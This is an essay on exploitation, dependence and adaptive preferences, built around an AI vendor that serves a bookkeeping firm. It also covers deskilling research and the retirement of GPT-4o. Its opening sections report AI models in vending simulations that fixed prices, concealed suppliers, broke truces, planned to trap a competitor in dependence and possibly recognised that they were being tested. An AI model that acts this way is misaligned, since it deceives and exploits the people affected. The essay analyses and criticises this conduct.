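Whether these prices were unfair is less obvious than the quotation makes it sound. Suppose a snack costs $1 wholesale and sells from the machine for $2.50. At a 75% markup Owen pays $1.75 and makes 75 cents, which is exactly what Opus makes, so they split the gain equally. Opus also gives up sales by restocking a rival. If half the customers who found Owen's machine empty would have bought from Opus instead, each snack it sells him costs it 75 cents in lost profit on average. At $1.75 it would only break even. (The $1 and the half are invented, since the reports don't give them.)

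Opus 4.6's other behaviour gives more cause for concern. It had persuaded all three competitors to adopt the $2.50 price for standard items, and $3 for water. Inc. also reports that Opus steered rivals to expensive suppliers and kept its own cheap ones secret. Neither report links this to Owen's shortage, but if it was the reason he ran short, Opus helped to cause the need it profited from, and the nonworseness claim wouldn't excuse it.

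No person went hungry or lost money in the simulation, and it isn't clear that GPT-5.2 has interests that a high price could harm. The episode shows that a model told to maximize profit can notice a competitor's desperation and treat it as a reason to charge more, without anyone suggesting it. It doesn't show how often the model would do this to a real customer, since the instruction pushed it towards hard bargaining and it may have realized that this was a test. In Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the AI ethicist Henry Shevlin says that models now have a good grasp of their situation, including training and testing. He thinks misbehaviour is less likely in publicly released versions, which have had more safety training.

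Later tests suggest that the episode wasn't a fluke, though they all come from the same company's simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* lists several kinds of misconduct by Opus 4.6 and two later models, including using control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. But it also performed worse, so a company may be tempted to choose a harsher model. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that it broke 11 truces and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs.

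In the case closest to the bookkeeper's, reported in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to become a competitor's wholesaler and wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Opus 4.6 took advantage of a shortage when a competitor asked for help, whereas Fable 5 intended to create the dependence first and then set the prices. Fable 5 therefore couldn't have defended itself by saying that the competitor would have been no better off without its involvement.

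## Judging consent given after options have narrowed

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's owner now says that she wouldn't take her bookkeepers back even if they applied tomorrow. Three years ago she was happy to employ them, but now she mostly remembers the quarrels over holidays and the resignations in tax season. If she means it, the vendor can defend the renewal with a new argument, that she isn't stuck with its service because she already has what she wants.

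The vendor could compare her to Olsaretti's Wendy, who lives behind an electrified fence but stays voluntarily because she loves her city. But Wendy might once have wanted to travel and lost the wish after years behind the fence. Philosophers call such a preference adaptive, meaning that a person formed or changed it in response to narrowed options. They disagree about how much weight it deserves.

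### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour, and stops wanting them. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story against the utilitarian idea that a society should satisfy people's wants. That idea implies that the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them. Elster asked why justice should be measured by satisfied wants when the process that shaped those wants had already taken the choice away.

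LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster meant an unconscious process. Wanting what you can't get is painful, and the mind relieves the pain by dropping the want. Elster describes only this process and makes no claim about what is good for the fox. The fox's preference would still be adaptive even if the grapes would have made him ill.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum care more about the result, and judge how well people live by what they can do and be. They use adaptation to explain why deprived people often report being satisfied. Sen cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Nobody can tell from the answers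 whether the widows felt well or thought their aches weren't worth mentioning, but in either case a government that relied on the survey would have sent its doctors to the widowers.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, accepts that, as a consequence of this view, her list of what governments should make possible for everyone includes things many women have not wanted for themselves. She answers the charge of paternalism partly by asking governments to secure these opportunities and let each woman decide whether to use them.

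Sen and Nussbaum write about people who lack food, safety or schooling, so their argument barely applies to the owner of a small firm. Elster's argument does apply to her, because a comfortable person can also talk herself out of wanting what she has lost.

### Several ways to stop wanting something

The owner's remark that she doesn't want bookkeepers could have several explanations. She may still want staff but have given up on hiring because nobody answers her advertisements. She may have persuaded herself, like the fox with the grapes, that bookkeepers were always more trouble than they were worth. She may have found that she likes a quiet office and has more time for clients. Or, to avoid spending ten years missing her old team, she may have deliberately taken up advisory work that she could learn to enjoy without them.

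Elster called the last of these character planning and didn't object to it. According to Ben Colburn, the difference is in what the person can know. The fox can keep his opinion of the grapes only while he doesn't see how he came to hold it, whereas the planner knows what she is doing. Her adjustment may even give her more control over her life.

### Should adapted preferences count?

Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers would ignore every preference a person would not have had with better options. Such a rule would discount ordinary preferences, because most people want a career, a home and a partner from roughly the range they could realistically get. Ancient philosophers such as the Stoics recommended fitting one's desires to one's circumstances, and someone who loses her sight and comes to love radio drama has done nothing irrational. The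 rule would disregard her enjoyment as well as the fox's excuse that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour.

Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A person who keeps wanting the impossible gives up satisfactions within reach and gets nothing in return. Bruckner separates the good cases from the bad by whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection.

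The philosopher Serene Khader makes a different objection, drawn from work on women in poor countries. A woman who goes along with an unfair custom may be making the best of bad options, but outsiders often conclude that she has come to believe in it. A wife who eats last because she depends on her husband's goodwill may want more food as much as anybody does. An aid worker who decides that her preferences are warped is likely to stop asking what she wants, although she could tell him.

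Khader still thinks some adapted preferences deserve suspicion. These are preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in bad conditions, and that she would probably give up in better ones. But Khader treats that suspicion as a reason to improve the conditions and talk with the person, not to overrule her.

Dismissing people's stated wishes is also unfair to those with the fewest options. They have had the most to adapt to, so their word would count for least. The Brazilian order against paying for iris scans raised the same problem. Correcting a false belief is much less insulting than dismissing a wish. If the owner thinks her old staff made constant mistakes, someone can show her the files from those years and let her draw her own conclusion.

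### Two tests

One test is whether the person would make the same choice if the lost options came back. Another, close to Bruckner's, is whether she would endorse how her preference formed if she knew about it. The tests give different results for the owner depending on what happened to her.

| Why the owner says she doesn't want staff | Would she choose the same if hiring were easy? | Would she endorse how she came to say it? |
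|---|---|---|
| She has given up on hiring | No | Her preference never changed |
| She has persuaded herself that staff were always trouble | Perhaps not | Probably not |
| She has found that she likes working without them | Yes | Yes |
| She has deliberately learned to enjoy other work | Perhaps not | Yes |

The tests disagree in the last row. A prisoner who teaches himself to love chess may never play again once he is free, but that doesn't make his love of chess in prison a delusion. Restoring the options shows whether a preference depended on the constraint, and some reasonable preferences do. The test can also miss a preference that rests on a false belief, since a fox who has believed for years that the grapes are sour may walk past them even after someone lowers the branch.

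Asking whether the person endorses the process avoids both mistakes, but she may have adapted to the process too. A woman raised to obey may approve of having been raised that way. Her approval means more if she knows the relevant facts and has met people who live differently, which brings back part of the first test. So it seems best to use both tests, relying more on endorsement to judge what she wants now and more on restored options to judge what she lost when her options narrowed.

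To apply them to the owner, someone would have to tell her how her options narrowed. She may not mind if the vendor simply sold her a good service, but she may see her change of heart differently if the vendor removed the download feature so that she couldn't leave. She could then test the change of heart cheaply by hiring a part-time bookkeeper for a month or visiting a firm that still has a team. Her original decision is weak evidence of how she felt about having staff, because replacing them gained her 1,500 a month at the time, and even an owner who loved having them around might have done it.

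### What her preference can justify

Suppose she passes both tests and really does prefer to work without staff. That is a reason to keep the service, but it doesn't justify a fee of 4,000. If she could go back to using bookkeepers, then on money alone she would stay at any fee up to 2,000. If avoiding the work of managing people were worth 400 a month to her, she would stay at up to 2,400. She would freely pay 4,000 only if avoiding that work were worth 2,000 a month, two thirds of what she used to earn.

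The preference also affects what counts as a fair price. If going back to having staff would now feel like a loss of 400 a month, her old fallback is worth 2,600 to her instead of 3,000, and the fee that splits the gains equally rises from 1,100 to 1,300. If she has discovered that she likes working alone, the vendor can reasonably say that its service is worth more to her than either of them expected. But if the vendor blocked her way back and she then came to dislike having staff because she could no longer have them, it would be charging her an extra 200 a month for the effect of its own obstruction.

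Her consent to the renewal can still be valid. Somebody has to decide for the firm, and she is better placed to do it than a court or a philosopher who suspects her of sour grapes. But her contentment is poor evidence that the vendor did her no harm, because she may be content partly as a result of the harm. (What a vendor owes a customer who has come to rely on it is a further question.)

### Doctors who work without the AI

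An AI service can narrow someone's options without changing what she wants, by leaving her less able to do the work herself. A business owner may say that she doesn't want to keep her own books when in fact she no longer can. The difference affects the remedy, since practice may restore a skill but won't necessarily change a preference.

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using AI to flag possible growths, switching it on for some days and off for others. It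 compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it. If that is right, the doctors had lost concentration more than knowledge.

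The AI may not have caused the fall, though. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in about the same length of time. Busier doctors might have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no record of this. Zhou (2025) singles out that gap as important in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study for American gastroenterologists. Later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Even with the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% from before it arrived, although that difference could be chance.

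A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away, and counted the examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
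|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

Both results could be true. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Their trial was also too small to settle the matter. Its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

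Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, though three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Doctors plausibly perform worse on days without AI, but nobody has shown that they permanently lose the ability. None of this research examined whether the doctors still wanted to work without AI.

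A doctor whose attention has slipped can recover it, perhaps within weeks, but the bookkeeping firm's ability was mostly in its staff, who now have other jobs.

### Programmers who never learned the skill

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial on learning, run as part of research at Anthropic. The trial recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises with it. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

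Participants who had used the assistant scored on average 4.15 points lower out of 27 and weren't significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The group without AI had run into more errors during the exercises and had to fix them alone.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything finished fastest, in about 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. But the programmers chose their own approach, so the second group may have been keener to learn from the start.

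The participants in this trial failed to gain an ability rather than losing one, because none of them had used the library before. The researchers measured this within the hour. For the owner, the result matters most if she plans to hire a trainee to protect herself against the next price rise. A trainee who passes every question to the AI service may be no more able to replace it after a year than on the first day.

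In an early pilot of the trial, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in another pilot despite explicit warnings. This is very weak evidence that they no longer wanted to work unaided, because they were paid workers with good reason to finish quickly.

Observational data over a longer period suggest something similar. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Signs that AI was replacing practice went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users linked to the rosters of elite contests. This is consistent with strong programmers using AI to practise better and others using it to avoid practising, but the data can't show that AI caused the difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that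 firmer answers are scarce because the huge records of how people use AI don't measure what they learned, and the experiments that do measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

### People who come to need a chatbot

Emotional reliance is closer to a change in what people want. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The outcomes included emotional dependence, measured on a scale from 1 to 5 with questions about distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it.

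People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up more dependent on it, lonelier, and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores. But most people weren't very dependent. The average dependence score early in the trial was 1.45, and participants used the chatbot for an average of about five minutes a day.

The researchers assigned the type of chatbot but not how long people used it, so lonelier or more attached people may have chosen to talk longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

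The trial gives some evidence that people who use the chatbot heavily also tend to feel they need it, but it doesn't show that the use created the need or that anyone lost the ability to make friends. To test whether people's preferences had adapted, researchers could randomly vary how long people use a chatbot, take it away for a month, help them see more of other people, and then ask whether they want it back.

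## What the stronger party owes to those who depend on it

Suppose the vendor only sold a good service, and never blocked the export or tried to trap anyone. Under most of the accounts so far, it would do nothing wrong by closing down once the contract runs out. Robert Goodin's theory of responsibility implies that it owes the firm's owner something before it closes, regardless of what it did or promised.

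### Duties without promises

Most people think they owe more to their children, friends and clients than to strangers. A common explanation is that they agreed to these extra duties. Ethics of Global Responsibility's *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* uses the name voluntarism for the view that people have special duties only if they freely accepted them.

Goodin thinks these duties come from vulnerability. According to Ethics of Global Responsibility's *The Vulnerability Principle*, he holds that we acquire special responsibilities to protect other people's interests to the extent that those people are specially vulnerable to, or dependent on, our choices. The duty therefore grows with the dependence.

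Suppose a man is drowning off a beach that is empty except for one woman walking past. She has promised him nothing, but he will die unless she acts. A voluntarist can say that everyone has a general duty to rescue people, and that it happens to fall on her. Goodin would say it falls on her because she is the one with a special ability to help.

Goodin also uses vulnerability to explain familiar duties. A patient under anaesthetic can't supervise his surgeon, which helps to explain why she owes him more than a decorator owes a customer, even if both signed a contract. Ethics of Global Responsibility's *Professional Responsibilities* describes Goodin's view that clients' vulnerability shapes what doctors, lawyers and teachers owe them, including duties to benefit them as well as to avoid harming them.

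Another rival view is that whoever causes a problem should fix it. A vendor that removed the download feature would then owe the owner her records, while one that only sold a good service would owe her nothing. Goodin assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm now, so she has a claim in both cases. He can still say that the vendor that removed the feature owes her more, because it also wronged her.

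The principle seems to create too many duties, though. A man in love with a woman who barely knows him is very vulnerable to her choices, but she doesn't owe him a date. Or suppose a programmer in the next town, who has never heard of the bookkeeping firm, is the only outsider who can convert its records. Goodin could say that the programmer has a reason to help, which his other plans may outweigh. The vendor's reason is harder to outweigh, since it invited the owner to rely on it, took her money for three years, and can easily help. Her vulnerability explains why she needs protection, but how much a particular party must do about it seems to depend partly on their history with her.

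Goodin also says that a dependent person is most open to exploitation when the other party has more power, she needs what it supplies to protect her vital interests, she can't get it elsewhere, and the other party can withhold it at its discretion. The owner's case clearly meets every condition except the one about vital interests, which is less clear because she could close the firm and take a job.

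### Using someone's weakness

Allen Wood's article *Exploitation* (1995) also starts from vulnerability, but focuses on what the stronger party must not do. For Wood, exploiting a person means using her by taking advantage of a vulnerability, which he says we consider shameful to do and degrading to suffer. Unlike Ferguson, he doesn't think exploitation is unfair by definition, and he argues that a fundamentally just society could still be full of exploitation.

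Wood distinguishes the weakness an exploiter takes advantage of from what the exploiter gets out of it. In one of his examples, a patriot learns the scandalous secret of an official who collaborates with a foreign power, and blackmails the official into helping to overthrow the government. The patriot takes advantage of the secret and makes use of the official's post. Exploitation needn't be selfish, since the patriot may gain nothing for himself. In the renewal, the vendor takes advantage of the owner's lack of staff and makes use of her income.

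For Wood, the user's consent doesn't settle the matter, because he thinks most of us object to exploitation even when people agree to it. But his account gives no grounds for objecting to a vendor that closes, because the vendor is then making no use of her. Only Goodin's principle gives her a claim to some warning before it closes.

### When the dependent person was careless

Both accounts protect the owner even if she was foolish to let her staff go. This raises the problem of moral hazard: people protected against a risk may take more of it at someone else's expense. If the vendor must look after customers who can't leave, customers have less reason to make sure they can. Prices based on need have the same problem.

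The answer depends on how much the vendor owes. Suppose that if the service stops, an owner who has stayed prepared can immediately go back to making 3,000 a month. An unprepared owner, as before, needs eight months and 6,000 to rebuild, and makes 500 a month in the meantime.

| What the vendor owes when it raises its fee | Cost to the owner of being unprepared |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26,000 |
| Eight more months at the old fee | 6,000 |
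| The old fee for good | 0 |

Suppose that staying prepared costs 150 a month, or 5,400 over three years. If the vendor owes her nothing, the expense is worthwhile if she thinks the chance of a steep price rise is above about 21%. If it owes her eight months, that chance must be above 90%. So even a limited duty weakens her reason to prepare.

But the objection was about risks taken at other people's expense, and here the owner would bear the 6,000 while the vendor still made 300 a month during those eight months. If the vendor had to guarantee her income, though, it would be paying for her mistakes. The objection therefore supports limiting the duty to temporary help that costs the stronger party little, and leaving the dependent person to pay the costs she could have avoided.

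An English court took a similar view of carelessness in *Davies v Mann* (1842). A man had left his donkey on a public road with its front legs tied together, and a wagon driver going too fast ran it over. The court let the owner recover his loss even though he had been careless himself, because the driver could have avoided the donkey by taking care.

### What a supplier should do

A supplier should warn customers before it raises the price or ends the service. On Goodin's principle, the warning should be longer for customers who need longer to leave. Thirty days' notice might be enough for users of a music app, but it would be far too short for the bookkeeper.

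The stronger party should also let those who depend on it leave. For the bookkeeper, this means keeping the service running for eight months at the old fee (or at cost, if costs have risen) and handing over her records in a usable format. She would make 36,000 in those eight months at the old fee, more than enough to cover the 6,000 cost of rebuilding. The vendor could then ask any price for the next two years, but she would pay at most 2,250 a month, because leaving would bring her an average of 2,750 a month after the cost of rebuilding. Without the eight months' notice, an owner with no savings would pay up to 4,500 a month. Time to leave therefore protects her from most of the overcharging without anyone having to decide what a fair price is.

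A supplier shouldn't charge a customer more because it knows how much she needs its service. It can pass on higher costs or charge more for extra work. But if it checks her payroll to see whether she still employs a bookkeeper, and charges more because she doesn't, it is doing what Wood describes.

Finally, the vendor shouldn't foster reliance for gain, which means making it harder to leave without improving the service. Removing the download would do that. The vendor could also tell the owner what leaving would involve before she dismisses her last bookkeeper, though vendors would rarely want to.

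### Fiduciaries and data

The law already puts some powerful parties under stricter duties than these. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must act loyally in another person's interests and may not profit from the position without permission.

In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits. The nonworseness claim would excuse the trustee, because the child couldn't have had the lease anyway and so was no worse off. The law is stricter because a trustee who could keep such a lease would have a reason not to try hard to renew it for the child. A vendor that profits when its customers can't leave has a similar reason not to build an export tool.

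The law professor Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies which collect people's data should be "information fiduciaries". Like doctors and lawyers, these companies invite people's trust and learn a lot about them, and people can't easily check how their information is used. Balkin thought the companies' duties would be narrower than a doctor's. A search engine wouldn't have to look after its users' health, but it couldn't use their data against them. He and Jonathan Zittrain argued that a map app, for example, shouldn't accept payment from a pancake restaurant to send drivers past it. If the same rule covered business customers, the vendor couldn't search the owner's books for signs that she is stuck.

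Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors already owe loyalty to their company and its shareholders. A company that depends on targeted advertising makes its money by using data in ways that harm users, so they doubted it could be loyal to both shareholders and users. They also worried that the proposal would leave the companies' market power intact and distract from more drastic reforms.

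Balkin answered that directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a law can put users first. That deals with the legal conflict, but a company will probably test the limits of a vague duty if it has a strong motive to. The bookkeeper's vendor makes its money from fees, so its interests mostly match hers until the renewal, when they are directly opposed. Khan and Pozen's point about market power also applies to her, since a more loyal vendor would still be her only supplier.

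### What AI developers have said

AI developers have written rules about reliance into the documents that describe how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to foster excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, which is close to Bruckner's test for adaptive preferences. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other support in her life.

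OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it intends to optimize responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI updated the Model Spec to make explicit that the model should support and respect users' real-world relationships, and added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. For users under 18, *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* includes a commitment to encourage offline relationships.

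These rules are sensible, and they address the duty not to foster reliance for gain. But they govern only what the model does in a conversation, while people at the company decide the price and how long the model stays available. A chatbot could encourage a lonely man to phone his sister in the same week that the company doubles the price of his subscription. The companies also set these rules themselves and can change them, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match its document.

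### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. After protests, OpenAI restored it within days, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently withdraw the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

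Some GPT-4o users lost a tool they worked with, and others lost something they regarded as a companion. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the August protest. About 13% described depending on the model for work or other tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment. One user with a companion called Rui said that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui", so moving the old conversations to a newer model wouldn't have helped.

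The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are unlikely to be typical users. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts over eight months, which has the same weakness on a larger scale. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. (Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to classify them.)

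OpenAI (2026) said it made the final withdrawal of GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people use. It offered newer models with a choice of styles, such as "Friendly", and controls for warmth. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks longer than everyone else.

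If duties come only from agreement, OpenAI owed users what it had promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written in August 2025 that the company would give "plenty of notice" if it ever withdrew the model. Fifteen days is hard to call plenty for someone who had built a business around the model, though the first withdrawal had given users good reason to expect another.

If duties come from causing harm, what OpenAI owes its users depends on whether it made them dependent. It chose the model's style, and in April 2025 it rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o overly flattering. But the four-week trial of ChatGPT use couldn't show that heavy use makes people dependent on the chatbot.

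Goodin's principle doesn't require an answer to that question, but it protects people's interests, which may differ from their wishes. Small (2026), in *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'*, reports that OpenAI faces several wrongful death lawsuits that mention GPT-4o, and that critics thought the model agreed too readily with people in poor mental health. If the critics are right, OpenAI had a duty to protect some of the same users from the model. That would justify withdrawing it, or at least closing it to new users, but ending access abruptly could hurt people who used it to get through the day. They plausibly needed a gradual withdrawal, and help finding other support, more than businesses needed seven extra weeks.

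The 0.1% figure doesn't resolve this, since 0.1% of 100 million users is still 100,000 people. But such a small share is a reason not to keep the model forever, because running it takes staff and computers away from everyone else. A duty to keep it forever might also discourage companies from releasing models that people could become attached to.

On Wood's account the withdrawal wasn't exploitation, because OpenAI made no use of people's attachment by ending the service. Bringing the model back in August 2025 came closer to exploitation, since free users who missed it had to subscribe to get it back. But OpenAI didn't charge extra for it, and paying users had also complained. A company that withdrew a popular companion and then sold it back at ten times the price would be a much clearer example of exploitation.

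A fiduciary would have had to plan the model's retirement around its users. A doctor can close her practice for her own reasons, but she should warn her patients and pass on their records. Lai suggests similar arrangements for AI models, such as archives, optional access to old versions, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, people with some technical skill could still use it through the company's interface for developers. But Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI removed the version ChatGPT had been using from that interface, leaving only older ones. Digital Matters' trade blog post *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from the interface entirely on 14 January 2027.

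*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes one campaigner's October 2026 proposal that OpenAI publish the trained GPT-4o model without its training data or methods. This would end users' dependence on OpenAI more completely than any notice period, and the company wouldn't have to keep running the model. But if the dangers alleged in the lawsuits turn out to be real, nobody could withdraw the published model.

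## Judging the outcome of many voluntary exchanges

Suppose every supplier in a town meets the duties just described by giving long notice, handing over records and charging nobody more for being stuck. Suppose every customer also signs freely and understands the terms. The town could still end up in a state that none of its people would have chosen, because the tests so far apply to one offer at a time. Philosophers disagree about whether the overall outcome can be unjust when no single deal was. The best-known argument that it can't is Robert Nozick's example of the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain.

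### The Chamberlain argument

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks the reader to pick whichever distribution of wealth seems most just, perhaps equal shares, and calls it D1. Wilt Chamberlain, a star whom every team wants, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from each ticket to his team's home games. The fans cheerfully drop their quarters into a box with his name on it. A million people come during the season, which leaves him with $250,000, more than anyone else has. Nozick calls this new distribution D2.

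Everybody was entitled to their money under D1, and the fans chose to spend some of it on Chamberlain when they could have bought candy bars. People who stayed home still have what they had before. Nozick asks who could complain that D2 is unjust.

Behind the example is a general principle: "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." Nozick compares it to logic, where valid steps from true premises lead to a true conclusion, however many steps there are. The steps must really have happened. A thief's victims could have given him their money as a present, but that doesn't make the money his. So the principle doesn't protect a fortune that began in theft or fraud. (Past injustice can also spoil a single exchange, as Steiner and Ferguson argue.)

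Nozick argues against the view that justice requires shares to follow a pattern, such as equality or merit. Free exchange will upset nearly any pattern, so a government that wants to preserve one must keep stopping people from spending as they like, or keep taking from people what others gave them. Nozick says a socialist society would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults".

The example shows that Chamberlain and his fans wrong nobody by trading. The principle goes further and implies that nothing can be wrong with the overall outcome if nothing was wrong with any step.

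### Cohen and Rawls

Cohen (2009), in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (first published in 1977), argues that the people who stayed at home are affected too. They have as many dollars as before, but what they can do with them depends on how many other people have. If a few very rich players outbid everyone for the houses near the stadium, a neighbour who never bought a ticket can no longer afford to live there. Great wealth also brings power over other people, including people not yet born when the fans paid. Cohen thinks preventing that power is a good reason to limit how much anyone may accumulate.

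He adds that a fan buying a ticket is thinking about the game. She may also care about living in a society of equals, but if she alone stays home, she misses the game and Chamberlain gets rich anyway. A tax that the fans voted for would let her watch him play and still live in the society she wants.

Nozick addresses trades that make other people worse off only briefly, in a footnote, though the blog post *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) complains that he doesn't address them. He asks whether a transfer might change a third party's options, and replies by asking what we would say if the two parties had each used their own money to the same effect. This reply is weak when many people pay one person, because a million people with 25 cents each can't do what one person with $250,000 can unless they all act together. Gordon Barnes thinks Nozick's argument fails because Nozick neglected real-world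 questions about justice, but Rodgers and Rodgers (2017), in *Wilt Chamberlain Redux*, defend it against Barnes's objection about effects on outsiders.

John Rawls gave a different reply in "The Basic Structure as Subject" (1977). He argued that an agreement is fair only if people make it under fair conditions, such as a labour market in which neither side has too much power. Many separate agreements can undermine those conditions even when everybody behaves honestly, and no one who signs a contract can see this happening or prevent it. Rawls therefore wants people to follow simple rules in their own dealings, such as not lying or cheating, while institutions such as income and inheritance taxes keep restoring fair conditions.

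Nozick anticipated something like this. In the same footnote, he allows that a theory of this kind might accept his example "if kept in its proper place", with background institutions around it. But he says such institutions need their own justification unless people's voluntary actions produced them. That is a fair demand, and Rawls has an answer. If a contract binds because the parties made it under fair conditions, anyone who relies on contracts has a reason to pay for maintaining those conditions.

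### The waterhole and the spring

Even Nozick thinks that a series of permissible steps can lead to an outcome that limits what an owner may do. Under his version of the Lockean proviso, a condition from John Locke, nobody may acquire permanent ownership of an unowned thing if this worsens the position of people who could previously use it, unless the owner compensates them.

Under Nozick's version of the Lockean proviso, a person may not take the only waterhole in a desert and charge what he likes. He also may not buy up all the water, even from owners who each acquired their share properly. If every waterhole but his dries up, he still may not charge what he likes, though the drought was no fault of his. Nozick says it would be different if his survived because he took special precautions. Each owner's title carries what Nozick calls the "historical shadow" of the proviso, which limits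 the owner's rights if others end up badly enough off.

Nozick's proviso is narrow. A medical researcher who makes a life-saving drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because other people can still get the chemicals. A new competitor may ruin an existing seller without violating the proviso. Nozick also measures people's losses against how they would fare without private ownership, a very low baseline, and he believed that free markets would never actually violate the proviso.

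In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Friedrich Hayek, another defender of markets, describes the owner of a spring in an oasis. People settle there expecting to buy water at a reasonable price. Then a second spring dries up, and they must do whatever the owner demands to survive. Hayek calls this coercion, although he denies that refusing to sell is normally coercive. He suggests making such monopolists charge every customer the same price.

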